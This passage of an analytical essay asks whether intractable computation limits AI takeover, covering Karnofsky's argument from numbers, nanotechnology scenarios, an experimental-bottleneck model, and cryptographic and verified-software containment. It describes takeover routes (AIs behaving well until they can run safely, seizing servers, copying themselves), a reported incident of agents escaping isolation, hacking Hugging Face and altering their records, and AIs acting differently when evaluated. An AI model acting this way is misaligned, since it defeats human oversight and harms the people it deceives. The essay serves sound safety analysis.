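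More recent estimates start from the computers that companies already have. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would match the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis, the same output would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

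Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar figure by the second method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI reached the level of human experts without becoming more expensive to run. Today's AIs can't do everything those researchers do, so these figures describe how much work the computers could support, not how many people AI could replace now.

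AI agents are still far from a millionfold speedup. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the output of leading agents at about 100 tokens a second, roughly 12 times the rate of human thought by Epoch AI's measure. But if an agent needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did, a task that takes a person an hour would take it between 17 minutes and nearly three hours. For now, running many agents at once offers a larger gain than the speed of any single agent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the company's heaviest users were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work done in a day.

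### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky used his estimate to argue that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were smarter than people. Several hundred million copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies, until they rivalled the human population in number. He thinks most of us would be alarmed by a comparable case, in which a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet wanted to bring down our civilisation and could act only through the internet.

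Karnofsky argues that switching the computers off might not work, because the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade or pay people to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their usual work. From there they could develop weapons and build or take control of robots. He also thinks limiting the number of AIs might not be enough, because a single one that escaped could rent or hack into other computers and copy itself.

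None of this requires an AI to solve a problem that is intractable for people, so the hardness assumption has little effect on the argument, although the argument has other weaknesses.

One objection is that there may not be enough hardware. *Compute as People*, a newsletter article, calculates that all the Nvidia AI chips installed by the end of 2024 could have done the work of about 8 million people, compared with roughly a billion human knowledge workers. This is a good objection to the claim that AI could soon take over by numbers alone, but the gap could close quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that developers could run 25 times as many copies if they used a year's growth in computing for running AI to add copies of the same ability. Two such years would bring the total to the equivalent of more than 4 billion workers, and AI's own contributions to AI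 research might shorten that time.

More workers also don't bring proportionally more results. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* calculated that major advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that progress would surely slow if science shrank to its size in the 1700s. The replies are more convincing, but on either view a hundred million extra researchers would produce much less than a proportional increase in results.

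Another weakness is that Karnofsky assumes the AIs would work together against people. He sets aside why they would want to, and his answer to the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check depends on the same assumption. If many of the AIs stayed loyal to people, as Barak and Edelman expect, people would also have large numbers of AIs on their side.

There is some evidence that AIs can coordinate without permission. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. This makes it hard to argue that large groups of AIs couldn't organise themselves. But these agents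 belonged to one company and were working on similar tasks. Uniting AIs from rival developers behind a plan to take power would be much harder.

Copies should find some kinds of coordination easier than people do. The economist Phil Trammell notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that they can start with identical knowledge and share their results without years of education. But they also have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In a conflict, a trick that fooled one copy might fool all of them, much as the attack on KataGo worked game after game. Developers or the AIs themselves could reduce this problem by making the copies more varied, though their aims and methods would then be less alike.

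A third objection is that AIs depend on people to keep their computers running. Strange Loop Canon, another newsletter, reports that about 9 per cent of the AI chips in Meta's data centres fail each year, and that chips in heavy use last one to three years. Even at 9 per cent a year, AIs cut off from new chips would lose half the chips they had in a little over seven years. They would also need electricity, cooling and repairs from the first day. An AI that attacked humanity before it could supply these things without people would probably destroy itself.

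Karnofsky's scenario partly avoids this by having the AIs rely on human allies until they have enough robots and factories of their own. Building these would take time, and construction doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of minds planning it. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test each improvement. The delay would give people a chance to notice and cut off supplies. But they would have to know which computers to cut off, and companies would have a strong financial reason to keep supplying AIs that appeared to be doing useful work.

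## Takeovers that need a hard design to work the first time

In some takeover scenarios, the AI avoids the delay of building robots and factories by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials and then build whatever else it needs. This would take molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of making machines the size of large molecules with every atom in a chosen place. These scenarios depend on one very difficult invention, so the hardness assumption is more likely to rule them out than to rule out a takeover by sheer numbers.

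### From custom proteins to self-copying machines

Yudkowsky (2008) imagined one such takeover in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people learns to predict how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has general molecular manufacturing. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, in which the AI could do as much thinking as a person could in more than 19,000 years.

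The scenario in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) ends with the machines spreading around the world using sunlight and air, then killing everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as effective. *Contra EY*, a reply written a week later, notes that Yudkowsky gives no timetable but implies that people would have too little time to respond.

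Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AIs with very different aims might all want nanotechnology, or something even more capable, because it would help with almost any final goal.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still treat nanotechnology as their best guess in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think inventing it is mostly a matter of thinking, and they don't expect testing to take very long. But the takeover story in the book doesn't assume an AI can build things atom by atom.

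### What the plan requires

For such a takeover to work, a self-copying machine of this kind must be physically possible. NP-hardness has no bearing on whether a design exists, only on the work of finding one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Physics and chemistry determine how far an engineer could surpass them. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* mentions how easy it is to improve on bacteria as one of the questions behind deep disagreements in the field.

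The AI also has to find a workable design by computation, and the hardness assumption does apply to this step. Finally, the machine has to work after so little testing that nobody intervenes. Whether it can depends mostly on the experimental bottleneck, which is the limit on progress set by how long physical tests take. Intractability makes this bottleneck worse because an AI has to measure whatever it can't compute.

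The design doesn't strictly have to work on the first attempt. A useless batch of proteins looks like any other failed experiment, so an AI working in secret might get many tries. Yudkowsky thinks people are in a worse position, because their first failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

### Searching for a design

The AI needs a design that works, not the best possible one. The computer scientist Nick Szabo made this distinction when writing about assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He thought an exact search for assembler designs would take too much computation, but that a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best designs so far, might find many good ones.

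Szabo's suggestion requires simulation fast and accurate enough for the algorithm to tell good designs from bad ones. Under the hardness assumption, calculating the exact behaviour of strongly interacting electrons is intractable in general. Even polynomial-time methods can be too slow. The comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, mention accurate simulations that take about $n^7$ steps for a system of size $n$. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by 128, and a million times as much computing power allows systems only about seven times larger.

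A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by using parts that are easy to predict. Yudkowsky has argued, for example, that an AI could choose proteins that fold especially predictably. He also remarks in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. That is a good answer to anyone who infers from NP-hardness alone that the plan must fail. It doesn't show that an AI could predict everything else that matters, such as whether a protein will work as part of a machine.

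### When most designs fail

AI models can now design new proteins from scratch. But developers are still working on reliably predicting which designs will work as intended, according to Yassif, Teran and Palmer in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*.

A low success rate is only a small problem if tests can run side by side. Suppose a company wants a new enzyme for washing powder, and each design has a 10 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k designs works is

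$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which passes 99 per cent at k = 44. The company can test all 44 at once, so this takes no longer than testing one.

A machine made of many new parts is harder to get right the first time because every part has to work. If it has 50 untested parts and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of working, the whole machine has only a 36 per cent chance. The AI could test many versions of each part at once, but it would then have to test how the parts behave together. In Yudkowsky's scenario each machine builds the next, so some tests can't start until earlier ones finish. Ten stages with a two-week test at each would take 20 weeks, rather than the week or so he suggested.

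An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board and expect it to work the first time, because other people have already measured how every component behaves. Nobody has comparable data on the parts of a nanomachine. Without such data, even experts can be badly wrong about a first full-scale test. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

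### Luuk's model of the experimental bottleneck

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to ask how much intelligence can speed up research that depends on tests. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer, and drug development illustrates the problem well. There are perhaps $10^{33}$ drug-like molecules to choose from. A cleverer chemist would waste less time on bad ones, but making a promising molecule still takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. (A machine built for a takeover wouldn't need clinical trials, so its tests could be much shorter.)

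In the simulation, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time. Some are productive, meaning that they improve the agent's technology, and some become testable only after earlier discoveries. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is

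$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r.$$

If the smarter of two agents has intelligence $\beta_1$ and the other has $\beta_2$, the intelligence multiplier is how many times faster the smarter one makes its next discovery on average:

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_1)}{\pi(\beta_2)}.$$

Luuk compares an ordinary agent, with β = 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with β = 0.9. If half the hypotheses are productive, the multiplier is only 1.7, because random guesses often succeed. If one in 100 is productive, the multiplier is 8.3. As the productive share, r, approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9, its upper limit for these two agents.

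The table shows the average time each agent, including a perfect agent with β = 1, took to make every discovery it could make. A test takes one unit of time in the first four settings and 100 units in the physical ones.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect agent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
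| Most knowledge already available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital research with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical research with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Luuk argues that people who expect a very fast takeover face a dilemma. Intelligence makes a big difference only when most hypotheses are useless, but even then, every necessary test in physical research takes a long time. In the first two rows, adding useless hypotheses raises the multiplier from 1.8 to 7.5, mostly because the ordinary agent slows down while the superintelligent agent's speed hardly changes.

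The approval delays represent rules such as requiring several people to sign off on a dangerous step. In digital research, they make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower, because the smarter agent wasted little time before the delays were added. The smarter agent still finishes first, so delays like these would help people mainly if the approvers could recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

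### What the model assumes about tests

The perfect agent needs 902 units of time for physical research and 9.4 for digital research, which is about nine tests in each case. Physical research takes nearly a hundred times as long because Luuk made each physical test a hundred times as long as a digital one. The simulation therefore shows what follows if tests are slow, but it is not evidence of how slow the tests for a nanomachine would be.

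The ceiling of 9 also depends on the choice of inputs. If the less intelligent agent has β = 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling rises to 100, and the superintelligent agent is about 55 times faster in physical research. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't use the model to estimate how much faster than people a superintelligence would be.

In the model, intelligence can reduce only the number of wasted tests. It can't make a test shorter or run two at once. If the nine necessary tests didn't depend on one another, an agent with enough laboratories could finish them in 100 units of time instead of about 900. Luuk replies that parallel tests don't help when each depends on the result of the last, and that running many experiments requires money and permission, which people can withhold. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but how long depends on how many of the tests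 have to be done in sequence.

The model also requires a separate test for every discovery, even from the perfect agent. But an agent that already knew the right answers could build the finished machine and confirm all nine discoveries with a single test. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on this possibility, which the model excludes by assumption. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would change little because the perfect agent already needs close to the minimum number of tests, but that is true only if each test can confirm just one discovery.

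Luuk admits that the fixed length of tests is the model's strongest assumption, and that better instruments could make later tests much faster. He also accepts that his argument is weakest for purely digital attacks, where an AI can run tests at computer speed.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They agree that an AI would sometimes have to wait. Their analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse only cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. But they expect a superintelligence to need far fewer tests than people do, and to find quicker ones.

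A superintelligence might notice that existing data already contain the answer, or replace one slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones run in parallel. It could also test several things in one complicated experiment and separate out each result afterwards. If it still had ten plausible guesses, it might design a device that worked whichever guess was right.

Some of these savings could be very large. If one of 1,000 candidates works, testing them one at a time in random order takes about 500 tests on average. If each test can show which half of the remaining candidates contains the right one, ten tests are enough. *AGI Ruin* mentions the general limit that each bit of information can eliminate at most half the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Real experiments seldom come close to this limit, partly because tests that divide the possibilities so evenly are hard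 to find.

The historical examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give are less convincing. Astronomers first tested Einstein's general theory of relativity on new data in 1919, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as eight years after he made the prediction. They argue that nobody had to wait for this result, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But astronomers had spent a long time measuring that orbit, and an AI designing a nanomachine might need measurements that nobody has made. Luuk mentions the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

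The Human Genome Project's planners expected it to take 15 years, but it finished two years early because researchers greatly improved their methods and equipment. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years. Determined people can therefore shorten a bottleneck a great deal, but the project still took about 13 years. A superintelligence would presumably improve its methods sooner, though it would still have to build and check the new equipment.

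### The dispute over diamond-like machines

Much of the argument about nanotechnology concerns machines made of diamond or similarly stiff materials. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler described such machines, which would use mechanical force to place atoms one at a time, a process called mechanosynthesis. In the early 2000s, a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to do this with diamond and hoped to be selling working "nanofactories" by 2030.

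titotal describes in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* how far they got. In one early simulation, a tool tipped with germanium was supposed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. It failed four times out of five because the atoms came away with the tool. A later paper by the group said that a more advanced simulation showed the tool working every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that many such tools working close together could stick to one another.

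Experiments never settled the disagreement. The project's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. The team had more success after switching to silicon. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that no one had yet used this kind of equipment to build even a basic three-dimensional structure, and that "marauding swarms of nanobots" would not arrive soon.

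titotal guesses that diamond nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. A superintelligence would speed things up, but titotal expects slow practical work to limit it. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute, whereas someone in a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed.

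Failed forecasts support some scepticism about molecular nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. But few people have tried to build it. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics gave the subject little explicit attention. One experimental team's difficulties are weak evidence about what a much larger effort could achieve.

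Several commenters on titotal's essay objected that the difficulties of human researchers reveal little about what a superintelligence could do. One imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with perfect memories but almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of inventing working nanotechnology. This is only an intuition, but titotal's history of a short, underfunded project can't refute it. An argument from physics would be stronger, because no amount of intelligence would help if, for example, the necessary reactions required more energy than a tiny machine could store.

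Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a more useful way to argue about such cases, in which researchers choose a specific technology, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and estimate how long development would take. For nanotechnology, the estimate would depend largely on how many tests have to happen in sequence and how long each one takes.

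### Whether the example matters

Many defenders of Yudkowsky's argument say nanotechnology is only an illustration. In *For FAI*, an older forum discussion about whether nanotechnology was a good example, one participant said that a superintelligence would have a dozen such options and probably succeed with at least one. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say their guess about nanotechnology isn't critical to their case. They think people would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology offered an immediate victory.

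Commenters on titotal's essay debated how much ruling out one takeover method should reduce concern about takeover. In their analogy, someone predicts that a brilliant saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boiler, and an engineer then shows that the boiler can't explode. Some said this barely changes the danger, because the saboteur would find another way. Others replied that people naturally offer their most convincing example first, so its failure should lower our confidence in the prediction at least a little.

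Ruling out one technology that an AI could use to take control should lower our confidence in a takeover more if the other technologies could fail for the same reason. Suppose there are ten such technologies, each with a 20 per cent chance of giving an AI control. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent, and ruling one out reduces it only to 87 per cent.

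But suppose all ten require the AI to make a radically new machine work with very little testing. If there is a 50 per cent chance that this is possible, and each technology has a 40 per cent chance of working if it is, each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 50 per cent. Ruling one out makes it less likely that any AI could make such a machine work without extensive testing, so the chance that at least one of the other nine works falls to 37 per cent.

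The defenders' reply is therefore strong for alternatives that need no new physical invention, such as gaining control through hacking or working with human allies, but weaker for other inventions that also have to work almost immediately. As one commenter pointed out, easy nanotechnology is central to the story in which everyone dies without warning, because it lets an AI replace human supply chains before anyone notices. Without it, an AI might still take over, but it would probably need people's help for longer.

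## Can people build defences out of hard problems?

If some problems are too hard for any machine to solve, people could put those problems between an AI and whatever they want to protect. Adams proposes this in his essay for Pebblebed. Cryptographers already force an attacker to solve a hard problem to read a message without the key. Adams wants engineers to surround AI with similar obstacles, "boxes that no intelligence can escape", though he admits he has not worked out how.

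The AI researcher Paul Christiano had suggested a more specific version on LessWrong in 2010. An untrusted AI would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A person with the key would decrypt only the AI's answer. This kind of encryption slows computation enormously. Even if it were fast and unbreakable, someone would still have to read the answer and decide what to do with it.

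### What a good cipher guarantees

A well-chosen secret-key cipher gives the defender a huge advantage. The sender and receiver share a key of k bits, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try up to $2^k$ keys. At $10^{18}$ keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 trillion years. Each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work and adds almost no work for the users. A quantum search needs only about $2^{k/2}$ steps, but doubling the length of the key cancels that gain. The critics use the knapsack problem to argue that vast amounts of extra computing power achieve very little. Their argument works well here because the cipher's designers tried to make that true for anyone attacking it.

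The hardness assumption doesn't guarantee that any particular cipher is this strong. Nearly all ciphers need one-way functions to exist, which is a stronger assumption. The hardness assumption also implies nothing definite about fixed key sizes, such as those of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher.

The one-time pad is a cipher whose security doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. Its key is random, as long as the message and never reused, so the encrypted text is equally consistent with every possible message of that length. Even a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly would learn only the message's length from it. But the two sides have to deliver and protect keys as long as all their messages combined, which is impractical for most purposes.

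Strangers on the internet can't share a secret key in advance, so they use public-key systems. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. RSA, the best-known system, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described a hypothetical world, Minicrypt, where secret-key ciphers and digital signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible.

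### AI as a codebreaker

Adams writes that serious people mostly don't expect AI to make cryptography obsolete. Several results in 2026 made that expectation less reassuring, especially for public-key systems.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a mathematical flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026). The flaw was a symmetry that roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, it cut the work of recovering a key from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process. Claude also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES. Neither result affected systems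 in use.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging 1024-bit RSA signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. US standards stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013, so the attack was on an obsolete system.

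The savings were also modest. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, Antipov (2026) mentions a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs and four billion queries to forge one signature. The queries presumably go to the device that holds the key. If it answered 1,000 a second, the attack would take 46 days, and the owner could notice or limit the traffic. Ordinary progress also threatens short keys. Scientific American reports that an engineer at the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, compared with about 309 digits for a 1024-bit key.

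At the end of November, Anthropic published a more surprising result, a quantum attack on structured lattices. These mathematical grids are behind two of the new US standards meant to replace RSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the computation this attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than the cryptographers who wrote the assessment had believed possible. But at the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach.

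On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have withheld the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the new standards are unaffected. But they now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly.

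None of this contradicts the hardness assumption, because nobody has shown that breaking these public-key systems is NP-hard. It does show how difficult it is to choose a problem that will stay hard. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for basing cryptography on complexity theory, argues that confidence should come from surviving rigorous attacks. She denies that cryptography's foundations are crumbling (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but other cryptographers have made a similar argument. One of them, Matthew Green, says there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because standards bodies are still considering many new schemes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green makes an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem or we live in Minicrypt.

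AI attacks are a better test than human ones, but a superintelligence might still break a cipher that survives today's AI. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, because an AI that could break one would be more likely to break the other.

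CIRG also wants engineers to design systems that let them replace a broken scheme quickly. That protects future messages but not messages an attacker has already copied. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports a National Security Agency (NSA) warning that US adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

### Going around the cipher

In their 2016 Reddit debate, Branwen and the complexity theorist drew opposite lessons from the NSA documents Edward Snowden had leaked. The theorist mainly concluded that the agency had to ask Google for access because it couldn't break RSA. Branwen replied that the agency had also broken into the links between Google's data centres, and that being unable to crack someone's encrypted email didn't matter much if it could hack the laptop on which they read it.

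The theorist then imagined two people using purpose-built devices that were connected by a wire and could run only a text editor and RSA. Even a superintelligence could read their messages only by breaking RSA or getting physical access to a device. Branwen answered sarcastically that it was a good thing nobody could ever implement RSA wrongly or get that access. The theorist still thought the example showed that an AI wouldn't be omnipotent and that people would know what to defend. Branwen compared this to advising investors to buy low and sell high.

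The theorist was right that a strong cipher leaves fewer places to attack, and Branwen was right that people often defend the places that remain badly. RSA was an unfortunate example because a large enough quantum computer could break it. Two people who can run a wire between their devices could also exchange a secret key by hand.

Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a sound algorithm into code. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview had found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries before it found the flaw in HAWK. An attacker who copies a key from a badly protected server, or persuades an administrator to hand it over, doesn't have to solve any hard problem.

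Encryption is a particularly weak way to contain an AI that people have put to work. An AI that answers someone's email has to read it, so that person must give it the key or the decrypted text. Digital signatures are more useful. The controller of a power station could refuse any command without valid signatures from two engineers. An AI that lacked the engineers' keys couldn't forge their signatures, though it might still deceive them into signing.

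### Programs with proofs

The theorist's simple device suggests that programmers can deal with faulty code by keeping a program small and proving that it does what it should, a practice called formal verification. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that judges every program correctly, but a programmer needs a proof for only one program and can leave out anything too hard to reason about. For example, a loop that counts down from a whole number n to zero must stop after n steps. No such simple argument is known for a loop that applies the Collatz rule until it reaches 1, so the programmer would write something else.

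The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can use). In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C always behave as its specification requires, which rules out crashes and whole families of memory errors. They kept the kernel small and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof uncovered 144 more. In a later DARPA project, professional attackers started with full control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and seL4 stopped them from reaching the rest.

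The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Some of the same researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but hardware flaws are still a concern. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program infer secret data from how long operations take. A proof can't rule out such leaks if its model of the processor leaves out timing. The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. If it allows a program to send email, the proof doesn't rule out harmful emails.

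Proofs used to take too much work for most software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or roughly half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

AI is making long formal proofs much easier to write. The first version of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 85 times as long as seL4's proof, although lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable. But the Riemann hypothesis can be stated briefly, and mathematicians had already agreed on the statement, whereas seL4's specification runs to nearly 5,000 lines. If AI writes the proofs, most of the remaining work may be in deciding what a program should do and checking that the specification captures it.

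Unlike a cipher, a checked proof doesn't depend on any problem being hard. If the checking program works correctly and its rules of logic are consistent, even a superintelligence can't get it to accept a proof of something false. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write software and reject any that came without a proof. The AI would have to find the proof, which might be very hard, but checking it would be quick.

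### No general test for a safe AI

Computational limits also apply to people trying to find out whether an AI is safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) prove that no test can determine, for every program and input, whether the program would harm people. Their proof uses the same construction as the file-deleting program in the proof of Rice's theorem. Because a superintelligence could presumably run any program, they conclude that no algorithm could be guaranteed to contain it.

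The proof is correct, but it doesn't justify the title, because a guard could still block every program it can't prove harmless. The guard's usefulness would depend on how many safe programs it also blocked.

Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, gives a result about intractability instead. An AI has to follow rules containing words that each have two possible meanings. "Honest", for instance, could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting other people's mistakes. Some combinations of meanings conflict, and the problem is to decide whether any combination satisfies all the constraints. Young proves that this problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it, with a word for each variable and a constraint for each clause.

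The proof is sound, but Young goes too far in concluding that an AI that answers such questions quickly can't have checked its rules completely. That would be true of large, hard instances. Sixty ambiguous words allow about $10^{18}$ combinations of meanings, which the largest supercomputers could go through in minutes, and satisfiability solvers often handle far larger problems. Even a consistent reading might not be what the people who wrote the rules intended, and complexity theory can't settle that.

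Verifying neural networks directly is also hard in general. Young cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking certain properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. In the same work, they still verified several properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Today's leading AI models are many millions of times larger, so that success is no reason to think people could verify them the same way.

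### Systems built to be checked

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument from Rice's theorem to AIs that rewrite their own code. He shows that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether its safety will survive the next change. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. Melo and colleagues (2025) want developers to make such checks possible by building AIs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check of one version doesn't cover the next. He concludes that only a narrow AI, one that has stopped changing in any way that matters, can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

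That conclusion is too strong, because some guarantees don't depend on the AI's own code. A verified kernel that blocks a program's network access will keep blocking it however often the program rewrites itself, provided the hardware works as assumed. Gumbau Mezquita regards containment as giving up generality, speed or exactness, and blocking network access does limit what the AI can do. But the AI could still work on problems in any field and display its answers on a screen, so it wouldn't be narrow in the ordinary sense.

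Verifying that an AI can't reach the network is much easier than verifying that it will never cause harm, partly because nobody has a formal definition of harm. Today's leading models also come from training, so their behaviour has no specification comparable to seL4's. For now, people can prove more about the software around an AI than about the AI itself. Those proofs help only while the restrictions stay in place, and owners will often have commercial reasons to connect an AI to the network so it can do more work.

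## Which takeover arguments depend on intractable computation

To take control of the world, an AI would need a motive, the ability to succeed and an opportunity. Commercial pressure to connect AIs to more systems gives them more opportunity. The hardness assumption mainly concerns ability, and it defeats a takeover argument only if the AI would have to compute something intractable to take control.

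### Motive, ability and opportunity

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out one version of the takeover argument, which begins with AI systems that can outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also have objectives, which are a first step towards a motive, and they make and carry out plans to achieve them.

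People disagree about AIs' motives for reasons that have little to do with computation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate in which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Limits on computation don't help settle this, but they do make an AI's motives harder to discover, because no test can determine for every program whether it is safe. AIs can also recognise when someone is testing them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's claim that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

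An AI's opportunity to take over depends on what people have already built and connected. Luuk, who modelled the experimental bottleneck, distinguishes three routes to a fast takeover. In the first, a system that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past its safeguards. In the second, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can learn and gain control quickly. The third requires a new physical invention, and Luuk expects slow tests to delay it. Intractability matters most on this third route. On the first two, an AI might be unable to break a cipher but could often bypass it.

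### Bostrom's four stages

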